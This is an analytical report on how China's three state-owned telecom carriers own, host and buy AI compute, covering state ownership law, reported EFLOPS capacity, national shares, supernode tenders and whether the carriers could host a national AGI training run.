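# China's State-Owned Telecom Carriers and Central Enterprises as Hosts of AI Compute

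## Who controls the carriers, and what would count as consolidation?

The central government controls China's three big telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. They run most of the country's mobile and broadband networks, and in recent years they have become large owners of the computers that train and run AI.

Who controls the carriers matters to analysts watching for a Chinese national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These analysts mostly follow private labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, which build China's best-known models. But besides researchers, a very large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which state-owned companies already have. If Beijing wanted to gather computing power for one project outside the private labs, the carriers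 would be an obvious place to start. The questions are whether Beijing could do that and whether outsiders would notice.

### The state as shareholder

A central enterprise is a company owned by China's central government and supervised by the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). Local commissions supervise firms owned by provinces and cities. Sayari, a corporate-data company, counted 97 central enterprises in an undated guide, but mergers change the number. People's Daily (2026) reported that their combined assets exceeded 95 trillion yuan at the end of 2025 and that they invested 5.1 trillion yuan in fixed assets that year.

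Before 2003, various ministries created, owned and managed these companies. SASAC's *Interim Regulations on Supervision and Management* (2003) placed the new commission directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, and made it the investor. Under the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets* (2008), state assets belong to the state, which the law equates with the whole people. The State Council exercises that ownership, and SASAC performs the "contributor's functions" on its behalf, meaning it acts as the shareholder. SASAC is entitled to receive returns on the assets, take part in major decisions and help choose managers.

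The same law limits SASAC's powers as shareholder. SASAC decides on mergers, splits, changes of capital, bond issues and dissolution in a wholly state-owned company, though for important companies it first needs the government's approval. The company's board or managers normally decide on major investments and transfers of major property. The law also gives the company the right to possess, use and profit from its property, and bars SASAC from intervening in its business activities except as an investor. On paper, SASAC therefore has a clearer right to merge two state companies than to tell one of them which customer gets a computer hall.

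Practice follows the text only loosely. According to Asia Society's *State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC)*, the commission supervises the companies alongside the Communist Party's personnel office, the Central Organization Department, and the commission's performance scores heavily influence what the companies do. SASAC also issues notices to all central enterprises at once, as it has with its "AI+ special action", a campaign to have them adopt and supply AI. On big projects, it often coordinates with the Ministry of Finance, the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission, and the industry ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China's top SOE supervisor*.

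One of two bills that could change this legal wording is a revision of the 2008 law on enterprise state assets. The legislature gave it a first reading in April 2026, and NPC Observer's bill-tracking page, *Law of the People's Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets* (2026), still listed it as pending in May. Article 3 of the draft, reproduced in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国企业国有资产法(修订草案)* (2026), puts the management of enterprise state assets under Party leadership. The general provisions of the 2008 law do not mention the Party. But the same article keeps the principle that government and enterprise should be separate, so it gives little support for reading the change as a new power to command a company's machines.

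The other bill is broader and covers state-owned assets of every kind, from companies to land and minerals. It reached its second reading on 2 November 2026. *Draft law on China's state-owned assets submitted for second reading* (Xinhua, 2026) highlights a principle of coordinating development and security. *人大常委会丨国有资产法草案二审稿完善多项规定* (申, 2026) adds that the State Council would act as investor in large firms it considers vital to the economy and national security. The 2008 law already has nearly the same clause, so the bill would barely change the carriers' place in the hierarchy.

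### From parent group to listed company

Each carrier's name refers to at least two companies. The parent group is unlisted and is the central enterprise itself. Its subsidiary is listed on a stock exchange and publishes most of the figures outsiders use.

China Mobile is the largest carrier, with 1.014 billion mobile customers at the end of September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *China Mobile adds 3 million mobile subscribers in Q3* (2026). Its listed arm is a Hong Kong company whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since 1997 and in Shanghai since 2022. China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) puts the parent's stake at about 68.67%, almost all of it held through one holding company in Hong Kong and another in the British Virgin Islands.

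China Telecom had 442 million mobile users in June 2026, according to its *2026年第二季度主要運營數據* (2026). Its ownership structure is simpler, with the parent directly owning 63.90% of a mainland company listed in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, according to the shareholder list in China Telecom's *中國電信股份有限公司 2026 年半年度報告摘要* (2026). The ten largest holders also include investment companies belonging to Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Fujian provinces and an arm of State Grid, the state electricity company. Adding their stakes to the parent's brings the state's share to roughly 74%, though China Telecom says it knows of no agreement among these holders to act together.

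China Unicom reported 1.31 billion connections in June 2026, but 773 million of them were internet-of-things devices (China Unicom, *2026年第二季度運營數據*, 2026), so revenue is a fairer guide to the carriers' relative size. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile took in 538.0 billion yuan, China Telecom 260.5 billion (China Telecom, *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*, 2026) and China Unicom 201.4 billion (China Unicom, 2026).

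Unicom has the most complicated ownership of the three. The diagram in China Unicom's *Annual Report 2025* shows that the parent owns 36.5% of the Shanghai-listed company. The rest belongs to employees, the public and strategic investors who joined under a 2017 reform. The Shanghai company and the parent jointly own a British Virgin Islands vehicle that holds 53.5% of the Hong Kong-listed company. The parent holds another 26.4% through a second such vehicle, and public shareholders hold the remaining 20.1%. Multiplying the stakes through the chain gives the parent an economic interest of about 52% in the Hong Kong company, although the two vehicles together hold almost 80% of the votes.

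Outside shareholders do not prevent the state from winning votes. Under the 2008 law, the state shareholder's representative votes as instructed, and a parent group acts as shareholder in its own subsidiaries in a similar way. A listing does bring requirements on payment and disclosure. The law requires state-invested companies to do business on a fair and paid basis, so it would be legally questionable for a carrier to give its machines to a national project for nothing, but not to lease them at a reasonable rent. Listed companies must also publish accounts, though an unlisted parent that bought machines directly could keep them out of its subsidiary's reports.

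### Cards, clusters and EFLOPS

AI compute is computing capacity built on AI chips, as distinct from the general-purpose servers that run websites and databases. Chinese sources call it "intelligent computing" (智算). Buyers count it in cards, each of which is a single AI accelerator that slots into a server.

Training a large model takes thousands of cards, which repeatedly exchange partial results, so slow links between them leave expensive cards idle. A cluster is a large number of cards in one place, networked well enough to train one model together. A supernode is a smaller group, of dozens to hundreds of cards, with links so fast that software can treat it almost as one machine. A cluster can contain many supernodes.

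Carriers state their computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of arithmetic operations a second. The usual figure is peak speed at FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so an owner can report about twice the capacity for the same machines by switching to an 8-bit format.

Suppose a card peaks at 500 trillion FP16 operations a second. Two thousand such cards have a combined peak of one EFLOPS, and a cluster of 10,000 has a peak of five. No training run reaches the peak, because cards wait for data and for each other. If 40% of the peak went into useful work (engineers call this share model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU), the cluster would deliver two EFLOPS, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. This total is the figure to compare with a particular model's needs, because a training run is a fixed amount of work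 and EFLOPS measures speed.

A national total in EFLOPS also combines cards from different makers in different cities, so two carriers with equal totals could differ greatly in the largest single job they could run.

### Housing, owning, allocating and training

When someone says that a carrier "has" a certain amount of AI compute, the claim can mean at least four things.

Hosting may mean that the carrier houses the machines. China Unicom's annual report lists more than 1.1 million standard server cabinets, with over 72% in use. A tenant may own everything inside a cabinet. The carrier supplies the space, power, cooling and connection, and could withdraw any of them, but it has no right to run its own jobs on the tenant's chips. China Mobile's accounts reflect this difference by reporting data-centre revenue (19.0 billion yuan in the first half of 2026) separately from revenue from intelligent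 computing services (5.3 billion yuan).

Alternatively, the carrier may own the chips. Even then, published totals can overstate how much capacity it owns. China Mobile's 112.7 EFLOPS, for example, includes capacity rented from others.

Allocating compute means deciding whose job runs and whose waits. China Telecom reports 70.8 EFLOPS of its own but more than 118.8 EFLOPS "owned plus connected" through Xirang (息壤), its platform for sending computing jobs to machines in many places. The difference, about 48 EFLOPS, is capacity that the platform can reach but China Telecom does not own. Being able to send jobs to these machines does not imply control over them, just as a hotel-booking site can fill empty rooms but cannot evict guests. China Telecom describes Xirang as a way for customers to manage their own machines and use public capacity, and does not claim any power to override the owners.

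Authority is firmer within a single company. China Mobile set up an Office of Computing Power in 2026 as part of a push towards "centralized scheduling" of its resources. But China Mobile reports utilisation above 90% for its in-service capacity, and China Telecom reports 94%, so a big new project would have to displace existing users or wait for new hardware.

Finally, the machines may be training a model, but they may equally be answering chatbot queries, recommending videos or running a factory's inspection software. A carrier can fill a whole cluster with these other tasks without producing any model of its own.

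Consolidation, as a step towards a national AI project, means that one authority gathers AI compute and can assign it to a single training project. An order that reserved clusters at two carriers for one state-backed training run would count, even if every chip stayed with its present owner and the project paid full rent. A merger of two carriers would not count if their machines kept serving the same customers. Nor would a national marketplace for spare compute, however much it advertised. A carrier that trains its own model on its own cluster is doing ordinary corporate research, which would not count either.

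The 2008 law is clearest about changes of ownership, which are also the easiest events for outsiders to see. But consolidation could happen through reservations, leases and internal priorities, without any change of ownership.

### Four tests

A frontier training run is as large as the runs that produced the strongest models of its time. The carriers could quietly host such a run on the state's behalf only if four conditions were met.

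1. **There is enough compute.** The machines must exist and work, and the project must be able to claim them. Planned purchases do not count yet, and a tenant's chips count only if someone can take them over.
2. **The compute can be joined.** Cards scattered across provinces, or built by makers whose software does not mix well, may add up to an impressive total and still be unable to train one model at a sensible speed.
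3. **Someone has the authority and the skill to direct it.** These can come apart. An official who can clear a cluster of paying customers may have no team able to keep thousands of cards working on one model for months, and a good engineering team may have no claim on another carrier's machines.
4. **Visibility is low.** Outsiders would have to miss the change, or mistake it for the ordinary growth of a cloud business.

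A project that passed the first three tests and failed the last would still be a national project, but other governments could anticipate it.

There is some precedent for instructions to central enterprises that the public cannot fully read. In late September 2022, SASAC sent all of them Document 79, officially the *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises*, but did not post it online until the following April. The Wall Street Journal reported that the document required state firms in strategic sectors to replace their foreign software by 2027. An April 2024 English translation of the public version includes a note that the text contains nothing about removing foreign software. SASAC may therefore have left the most consequential order out of the published notice, but the press still learned of it within about eighteen months. A training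 cluster would be harder to hide than software because it needs a building and a great deal of electricity.

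## How much AI compute do the carriers have?

In mid-2026 the three carriers together reported roughly 230 EFLOPS of AI compute. That matches the peak speed of about 230,000 Nvidia H100 chips and is around a tenth of the national total. The combined figure is only approximate because the three companies count different things.

### What each carrier reports

China Mobile reports the most AI compute of the carriers. Its *2026 Interim Results* (2026) put its capacity at 112.7 EFLOPS, up from 92.5 in its previous annual results. Zhang Dong, a deputy general manager, gave a slightly lower figure of "over 107" at a Shanghai conference in July, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026).

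| What the carrier counts (EFLOPS) | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, self-built and rented | 61.3 | 92.5 | 112.7 | FP16 |
| China Mobile, self-built only | 33.3 | – | – | FP16 |
| China Telecom, own machines | 43 | 46 | 70.8 | None |
| China Telecom, own and connected | 77 | 91 | Over 118.8 | None |
| China Unicom, no word on rented machines | – | 45 | Over 45 | None |

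China Telecom added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own compute in the first half of 2026, bringing its total to 70.8 EFLOPS, which implies that it had 46 EFLOPS at the end of 2025.

China Telecom's reported compute is not directly comparable with China Mobile's, although the totals are close. *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (Ning, March 2026) lists China Mobile at 92.5 EFLOPS, China Telecom at 91 and China Unicom at 45. The 91 in China Telecom's annual report covers "self-owned and accessed" compute, and about half of it belonged to others.

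China Mobile's total has a similar problem because it includes rented machines. In mid-2025 it had built only 33.3 of its 61.3 EFLOPS and rented the rest, so China Telecom, with 43 EFLOPS, owned the larger fleet. China Mobile's self-built capacity had been 29.2 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025), so it grew by only about four EFLOPS in that half-year. The 2026 results combine rented and self-built machines in one number, so they don't show how much of the growth since mid-2025 China Mobile owns. Ownership matters for a national project because rented machines are available only until the lease ends.

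China Unicom is the smallest of the three and gives the least detail. It reported 45 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, and its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports that capacity "exceeded 45" by the middle of 2026. The company spent over 80% more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, so the flat figure may just reflect the delay between paying for machines and switching them on.

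Even so, the carriers have grown very quickly by the standards of a few years ago. A 2023 government plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power nationwide by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. China Mobile alone now reports more AI compute than that, though the planners may have used a different number format.

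The carriers' machines are spread across the country. China Mobile has large computing centres in Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, and in Harbin, in the far north-east. China Telecom has one in Xining, on the Tibetan plateau, with chips from Alibaba's T-Head unit and several smaller Chinese designers, and another in Shaoguan, in Guangdong, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. MLex describes all four. China Telecom says it concentrates on the eight regions the government has named national computing hubs. Nearly 90% of China's AI compute is in those hubs, according to the head of the National Institute of Data Development, quoted in August by Internet Info Agency (2026).

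### Converting EFLOPS into H100s

An H100 peaks at about 0.99 PFLOPS (0.00099 EFLOPS) in ordinary ("dense") FP16 arithmetic. China Mobile's July figure of 107 EFLOPS is therefore equivalent to about 108,000 H100s, and its newer figure of 112.7 EFLOPS to about 114,000. China Telecom's own machines are equivalent to about 72,000 and China Unicom's to about 45,000. Using China Mobile's newer figure, the three carriers' total is about 231,000.

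These numbers measure computing speed. The carriers have many more physical cards than the equivalent number of H100s, because most Chinese cards are slower than an H100. If China Mobile's cards averaged 500 trillion operations a second, it would need about 225,000 of them to reach 112.7 EFLOPS. The cards also vary a lot. China Telecom says its scheduling platform, Xirang, supports more than 20 types of chip.

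The conversion is most reliable for China Mobile, because China Telecom and China Unicom don't state the numerical precision of their figures. If those two quoted 8-bit speeds, their combined total would fall from 117,000 H100 equivalents to about 58,000. It would fall by the same amount if they quoted "sparse" speeds, which chipmakers get by letting the hardware skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Nothing in their results suggests or rules out either possibility.

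For comparison, xAI's Colossus, a large training site in Memphis, had around 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation in 2025. A year later, the three carriers' fleets across China add up to slightly more than Colossus had then, and the biggest American sites have since grown.

The largest clusters that the carriers describe are in the 10,000-card class, smaller than China's largest machine. At a Shanghai trade show in July 2026, the server maker Sugon presented the Dawning 8000, the first 100,000-card cluster made in China, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

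### A tenth of the national total

At a press conference on 20 July 2026, Xie Cun, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates the carriers, said China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute nationwide at the end of June, 177% more than a year earlier. The transcript in China Electronics News (2026) omits the numerical precision, but a Xinhua dispatch on the press conference specifies FP16, the format that China Mobile uses.

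Xie did not say whether the total covers every AI chip in the country or leaves out some of the machines that internet companies run for themselves. If it leaves some out, the carriers' true share is smaller than it looks. Another official count, from the National Institute of Data Development, put the total for the same date almost 10% higher, at 2,400 EFLOPS.

The carriers' share depends on which of their figures go into the sum:

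| Carrier compute included | EFLOPS | Share of 2,185 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the carriers own, rent or can reach | 276.5 | 12.7% |
| China Mobile with rented machines, China Telecom's own, China Unicom as reported | 228.5 | 10.5% |
| As above, but China Mobile's self-built machines only (mid-2025 figure) | 149.1 | 6.8% |

The middle row is the most reasonable estimate of the compute the carriers can use today. The top row probably counts some machines twice, since some that China Telecom can reach through Xirang may belong to the other carriers. The bottom row is too low, because China Mobile has surely built more since mid-2025.

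A separate figure also supports the low end. Caixin Global's *China's telecom industry stalls as traditional revenue dries up* (2026) gives 94.4 EFLOPS for the telecom industry at the end of 2025, about half of what the three carriers reported for that date. The lower figure may leave out rented machines, which would explain much of the gap, but this is only a guess. At 94.4 EFLOPS, the industry would have had about 6% of the national total at the time.

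The carriers' share also seems to be falling. In mid-2025 the national total was 788 EFLOPS, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). China Mobile's total and China Telecom's own machines made up 13% of that. A year later the two figures had grown by three-quarters but made up 8% of that year's national total.

Part of this decline may come from better counting. MIIT has been setting up an automatic system to monitor computing capacity nationwide, which could find machines that earlier surveys missed. The total doubled in six months to 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's report on figures from the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy. By the end of March 2026 it was 1,882, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Even so, the carriers would have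 to be growing unusually fast to be increasing their share, and their own figures do not show that.

If the carriers have a tenth of MIIT's total, others have almost 2,000 EFLOPS, or about two million H100 equivalents. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent hold a large part of this, but so do computing centres that local governments paid for. MIIT did not break the total down by owner.

Spending gives a rough comparison between the carriers and a big private company. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of about 127 billion a year. China Mobile, the biggest spender among the carriers, planned to put 37.8 billion yuan into computing networks in 2026, according to Ning. The carriers were also less keen to buy Nvidia's H20 chips than ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were before the United States restricted sales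 in April 2025, MLex reports.

A project that used only the carriers' machines would therefore leave out about nine-tenths of China's AI compute, so the carriers are poorly suited to gathering all of it. Their small share is weaker evidence about whether they could host one very large training run, which needs a single big cluster rather than a large share of the national total.

### The target for 2030

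MIIT's five-year plan for the industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for the total in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the National Data Administration's FP16 figure, so the target is presumably also in FP16. It would equal almost ten million H100s.

The target of a sixfold increase in five years requires growth of 44% a year, or 40% a year from the mid-2026 level. The total rose by 177% in the year to June 2026, so planners seem to expect to reach the target comfortably.

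The carriers would need about 980 EFLOPS in 2030, more than four times what they have now, to keep a tenth of the total. But the plan sets investment in information infrastructure of all kinds at 3.8 trillion yuan over the five years, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five. Unless AI machines get much cheaper, the carriers would have to take much of the money for them from spending on mobile and broadband networks.

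The plan also calls for clusters of 100,000 cards or more, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* (2026). Clusters that large would matter more to a frontier project than total computing power.

### Buildings and power

The carriers are bigger as data center hosts than as owners of AI chips. At the end of 2025, China Unicom had 1.10 million standard cabinets, or 8% of the 13.73 million in use across China, but its 45 EFLOPS made up less than 3% of the country's AI compute. By mid-2026 it had 1.15 million cabinets, which it rates at 2.5 kilowatts each, for a total of about 2.9 gigawatts.

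By a rough estimate, AI chips need only a small part of that space. At 500 trillion operations a second per card, 45 EFLOPS takes 90,000 cards. At a generous two kilowatts each, including their share of the server and the cooling, the cards would draw 180 megawatts, or about 6% of China Unicom's capacity. Ordinary servers, tenants' machines and empty cabinets account for the rest.

China Telecom's data centres have nearly eight gigawatts of power, the most of any carrier that publishes a figure, and include 16 campuses in the 100-megawatt class. China Unicom had seven campuses of that class at the end of 2025. On 4 December 2026, China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said the company would add gigawatt-class campuses, according to Caixin's *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区* (2026).

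China Mobile has 12 regional AI computing centres and 1,500 edge nodes, which are small sites close to users. An edge node can answer a chatbot query quickly or check images from a factory camera, but is far too small to help train a large model. China Mobile calls the full layout "4+N+31+X", meaning four hotspot areas, a number of central sites, one tier for the 31 provinces and the edge nodes. This layout suits a company with customers everywhere better than it suits a single giant training run, which would need most of the machines in one or two places.

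Spare cabinets also can't necessarily host AI chips. More than half of the power that China Telecom is adding goes to cabinets rated at over 100 kilowatts each, as much as 40 of China Unicom's standard cabinets. Older halls would need new power lines and cooling to take such equipment. But the carriers already have land, buildings and grid connections, which take a long time to get, so they could probably expand faster than a newcomer with the same number of chips.

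### Peak capacity and idle machines

All the compute figures so far are peak speeds, which no training run reaches. Some cards are also old or have too little memory for a large model, and many are in clusters too small to train one. Ning reports that China Mobile's total of 112.7 EFLOPS combines installations ranging from 100 cards to more than 10,000.

China Telecom has four clusters of 10,000 cards each. At 500 trillion operations per second per card, they would provide 20 of the company's 70.8 EFLOPS, and the other 50 or so would be in smaller installations. With cards twice as fast, the four clusters would provide 40. The largest single cluster would therefore peak at between 5 and 10 EFLOPS. Whether the carriers could join several sites for one run is a separate engineering question.

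China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 cards each by mid-2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026), up from 42 at the end of 2025. China Telecom has four clusters of that size, and China Mobile and China Unicom each report more than one. If each cluster is a separate facility, the carriers have at least eight of the 52. That share is somewhat larger than their share of the country's compute, so their machines are not unusually scattered by Chinese standards.

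The carriers say few of their machines are idle, reporting utilisation rates of over 90% at China Mobile and 94% at China Telecom. If taken literally, these rates leave less than 12 EFLOPS free at China Mobile and about 4 EFLOPS at China Telecom, together equal to about 16,000 H100s spread across many locations.

These percentages may overstate how much of the carriers' compute is being used. "In-service" excludes machines that China Mobile has received but not yet switched on, and there could be many of these because its fleet is growing so fast. Neither company defines utilisation, and both may well count cards that a customer has rented but left idle. Occupied cards also run below their peak. At an MFU of 40%, the 94% of China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS that is in use would yield about 27 EFLOPS.

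The signs of slack are clearer in the country at large. MIIT says that 71.4% of rack space in computing facilities was in use in mid-2026, leaving more than a quarter empty. China Unicom, at over 74%, is close to that average. These figures measure space and not chips, but officials have also worried about the machines themselves. In August 2025 a vice-minister, Xiong Jijun, called for more orderly construction and better use of existing capacity, Huanqiu reported. A year later MIIT was building a "computing supermarket" where owners can offer capacity to customers, which suggests that some owners have capacity to spare.

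The idle machines are therefore more likely to belong to other owners than to the carriers, unless the carriers' utilisation figures are badly inflated. The spare capacity is probably in smaller centres with weaker chips.

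## What are the carriers buying, and can they afford it?

In autumn 2026, China Mobile and China Telecom opened three tenders for AI supernodes that together could cost about 64 billion yuan before tax. China Mobile can clearly pay for its orders and China Telecom probably can too, even though profits are falling at all three carriers. The machines are less certain to earn back their cost, because AI compute still brings in only a small part of the carriers' revenue.

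### How a tender works

The carriers place their largest computing orders through centralised procurement (集采), in which headquarters buys for the whole company. Headquarters publishes a notice with the quantity and usually a maximum price, and suppliers bid. It then ranks the bidders and divides the order among several, giving the largest share to the highest-ranked. It publishes the candidates' names, sends award letters and signs contracts, and the suppliers then deliver.

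In July, China Mobile invited bids to supply about 3,840 cards in 480 servers for its computing centre in Hohhot, according to C114通信网's *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026). It split the order into two lots. In the larger lot, the top-ranked bidder would supply 1,920 cards and the runner-up 768. In the smaller lot, the shares were 768 and 384. If a lot had only one winner, that company would supply all of it. China Mobile would reject any bid above its price ceiling.

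Four companies shared China Mobile's August order, worth about 1.29 billion yuan before tax, according to 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). The order extended an April purchase of 6,208 cards for 2.06 billion yuan. Between the two purchases, Hohhot is due to receive just over 10,000 new cards.

Some published prices include value-added tax, which is 13% on equipment, and others don't. Changjiang Computing, the biggest Hohhot winner, bid about 621 million yuan before tax, but 证券时报's *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目* puts its award at over 700 million. Adding the tax to the bid gives about 702 million, so the two figures agree.

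### One order, from notice to award

On 29 September, China Mobile invited bids for 20,480 cards in what it called new-generation supernodes, along with 448 network switches and 82 sets of storage equipment. It named five candidates on 28 October. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) lists their shares and puts the whole order at 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan.

| Supplier | Cards | Share of the order |
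|---|---|---|
| Huakun Zhenyu | 6,144 | 30% |
| Powerleader | 5,120 | 25% |
| Huaqi Zhihui | 4,096 | 20% |
| Baixin | 3,072 | 15% |
| Shenzhou Kuntai | 2,048 | 10% |

Huaqi Zhihui belongs to Dahua, a listed company that became known for surveillance equipment. Before the bids were submitted, Dahua told investors to expect a contract of at most 2.05 billion yuan. In a second filing on 2 November, it raised this to 2.63 billion yuan including tax. The lower figure is about what the fourth-place bidder would have received, so Dahua apparently had not expected to come third.

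The same filing gives a delivery period of 30 days, but Dahua had not yet signed a contract. The filing also discloses that China Mobile's parent group owns more than 5% of Dahua, so two directors did not vote on the deal.

Digital China, which owns Shenzhou Kuntai, announced on 24 November that the award letter had arrived, TMTPost reported. The process had taken eight weeks. If the 30 days run from about 24 November, the cards should arrive around the end of the year, and the 112.7 EFLOPS that China Mobile reported for the middle of 2026 doesn't include any of them.

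### What a card costs

Digital China bid 11.666 billion yuan before tax. Each bidder prices the whole order, so this figure covers all 20,480 cards, at about 569,600 yuan each. Digital China's own tenth of the order is worth about 1.17 billion yuan. Dahua's price per card is almost the same. Its award of 2.63 billion yuan is 2.33 billion before tax, or about 568,000 yuan for each of its 4,096 cards.

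These prices include each card's share of the server, the fast links inside the supernode, the switches and the storage, so the chip itself costs less.

On 20 November, China Mobile opened a second tender, for 52,160 cards, and planned to choose six or seven winners. At the price of the September order, these would cost 29.7 billion yuan before tax. The brokerage Guolian Minsheng used the same method and got about 30 billion, according to 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026). The actual price could differ, especially if the new order includes more or less storage and networking.

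### China Telecom's order

Four days before that, China Telecom had invited bids for 5,248 AI servers and related equipment, with a ceiling of 25.788 billion yuan including tax, Caixin reported. The contract runs to the end of 2027, according to 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026), which also cites a trade publication calling the order the largest single supernode purchase by a carrier. China Mobile's second tender probably surpassed it, since the estimate for that tender is well above China Telecom's pre-tax ceiling of 22.8 billion yuan.

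China Telecom counted its order in servers, not cards. If each server holds eight cards, as in Hohhot, the order comes to about 42,000 cards at no more than 544,000 yuan each before tax. That price is within 5% of China Mobile's, so eight cards per server is a reasonable guess.

Press reports put the two November tenders together at more than 55 billion yuan, but that figure adds a pre-tax estimate for one to a tax-inclusive ceiling for the other. The two come to about 52.5 billion yuan before tax, or 59.4 billion with tax.

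| Supernode order (2026) | Size | Cost before tax (yuan) | Stage reached | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, Hohhot, April | 6,208 cards | 2.06 billion | Suppliers chosen | Ascend, reported |
| China Mobile, Hohhot, July | 3,840 cards | 1.29 billion | Suppliers chosen | Ascend, reported |
| China Mobile, September | 20,480 cards | About 11.7 billion | Suppliers chosen | Probably Ascend |
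| China Telecom, November | 5,248 servers, perhaps 42,000 cards | Up to 22.8 billion | Bids invited | Unknown |
| China Mobile, November | 52,160 cards | About 29.7 billion (estimate) | Bids invited | Unknown |

China Mobile's September and November orders total 72,640 cards. If each card peaked at 500 trillion operations a second, they would add 36 EFLOPS, or about a third of the company's mid-2026 capacity. Cards twice as fast would add about 73. At the same two speeds, China Telecom's order would add 21 or 42 EFLOPS to its own 70.8.

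### Orders that add little AI compute

Some very large server orders contain few AI chips or none. In June, China Telecom bought 40,000 "high-performance servers" for about 11.5 billion yuan, almost as much as China Mobile's September order. That is about 288,000 yuan per server, half the price of a single supernode card. Changjiang Computing won over 1.6 billion yuan of this business with servers that use general-purpose ARM processors, according to 证券时报's *超16亿元 烽火通信旗下长江计算中标中国电信高性能服务器集中采购项目*.

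China Mobile bought 17.7 billion yuan of ordinary servers for 2026 and 2027, according to C114通信网's *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (2026). That is one and a half times the value of the September supernode order.

Storage is harder to classify, because a long training run needs it for data and for regular backups of the half-trained model, but it adds nothing to the EFLOPS total. C114通信网's *23.35亿元！中国移动智算存储集采，规模为640套* (2026) reported that China Mobile invited bids in October for 640 sets of AI storage equipment, at up to 2.34 billion yuan before tax.

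### Whose chips are inside?

The winning companies assemble servers and buy the AI chips from someone else, so their names don't settle whose chips the carriers are getting.

The Hohhot orders are the clearest case. 快科技 reports that both are for supernodes built on Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN, the software that developers use to program the chips.

The evidence strongly suggests that China Mobile's September order is for Ascend cards. Huakun Zhenyu and Powerleader, which also won shares of the July order for Hohhot, will supply 55% of the cards. 智东西 describes all five winners as hardware partners in China's domestic computing industry, but doesn't name a chipmaker. The prices also support the inference. Dahua's and Digital China's prices per card differ by less than half a percent, as did rival bidders' prices within each Hohhot lot. Companies that buy the same expensive part from the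 same supplier would tend to bid similar prices, though bidders who know the price ceiling may also cluster just below it.

But the carriers could also buy from Huawei's competitors. Inspur, Alibaba, H3C, ZTE and Baidu have announced supernodes since September, according to Securities Times. H3C's comes in sizes from 32 to 1,024 cards.

The exact chip is harder to identify. A card in the September order costs about 70% more than one in Hohhot, and "new-generation" suggests a newer model, but the extra switches and storage could explain part of the price difference. A summary of broker research on 中财网 presents the carriers' tenders as part of the growth in Ascend sales. It reports that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes are in place and that the newer 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but does not match either chip to an order.

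China Telecom calls its machines the "N series", which doesn't identify the chip either. The names of the winners will give a better clue.

The chip supplier also determines how much protection a carrier gets from splitting its orders. With five suppliers, China Mobile can cope if one fails to deliver, but if all five depend on Huawei, a shortage of Ascend chips would delay the whole order.

### What China Mobile plans for 2027

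At a conference in Guangzhou on 6 November, China Mobile's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, described the company's plans for 2027. News reports of the speech conflict on two points.

Reports differ on whether China Mobile's figure of 500 billion yuan is investment or procurement. The subheading of Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) calls it investment, but a 每日经济新闻 reporter at the conference described it as planned procurement, with 100 billion yuan of investment in computing. 财联社's *2027年中国移动计划算力投资逾1000亿元* (2026) also calls it procurement, and adds more than 100 billion yuan for buying and selling phones and other devices.

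China Mobile's 500 billion yuan figure almost certainly refers to procurement rather than investment. The three carriers together were expected to invest only 259.6 billion yuan in 2026, according to a Zhongyuan Securities estimate that 东方财富网 cites, so 500 billion from China Mobile alone would be nearly twice that. Procurement can be much larger than investment because it includes goods the company resells and services it uses up.

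The other conflict concerns gigawatt campuses, data-centre sites designed for about a billion watts of power. According to Caixin's subheading, China Mobile is building two in 2026 and three in 2027. In the article itself, Chen says that work started on three in 2026 and that two more will follow in 2027, for a total of seven. 财联社 quotes Chen the same way, so the subheading is wrong. The total implies that two campuses existed or were under way before 2026.

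Chen expected the three new gigawatt campuses to start with a combined 1.5 gigawatts, less than their full capacity. China Mobile can build quickly, however. Chen said it had built a 170,000-square-metre computing centre in Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, in three months and had its capacity ready in five.

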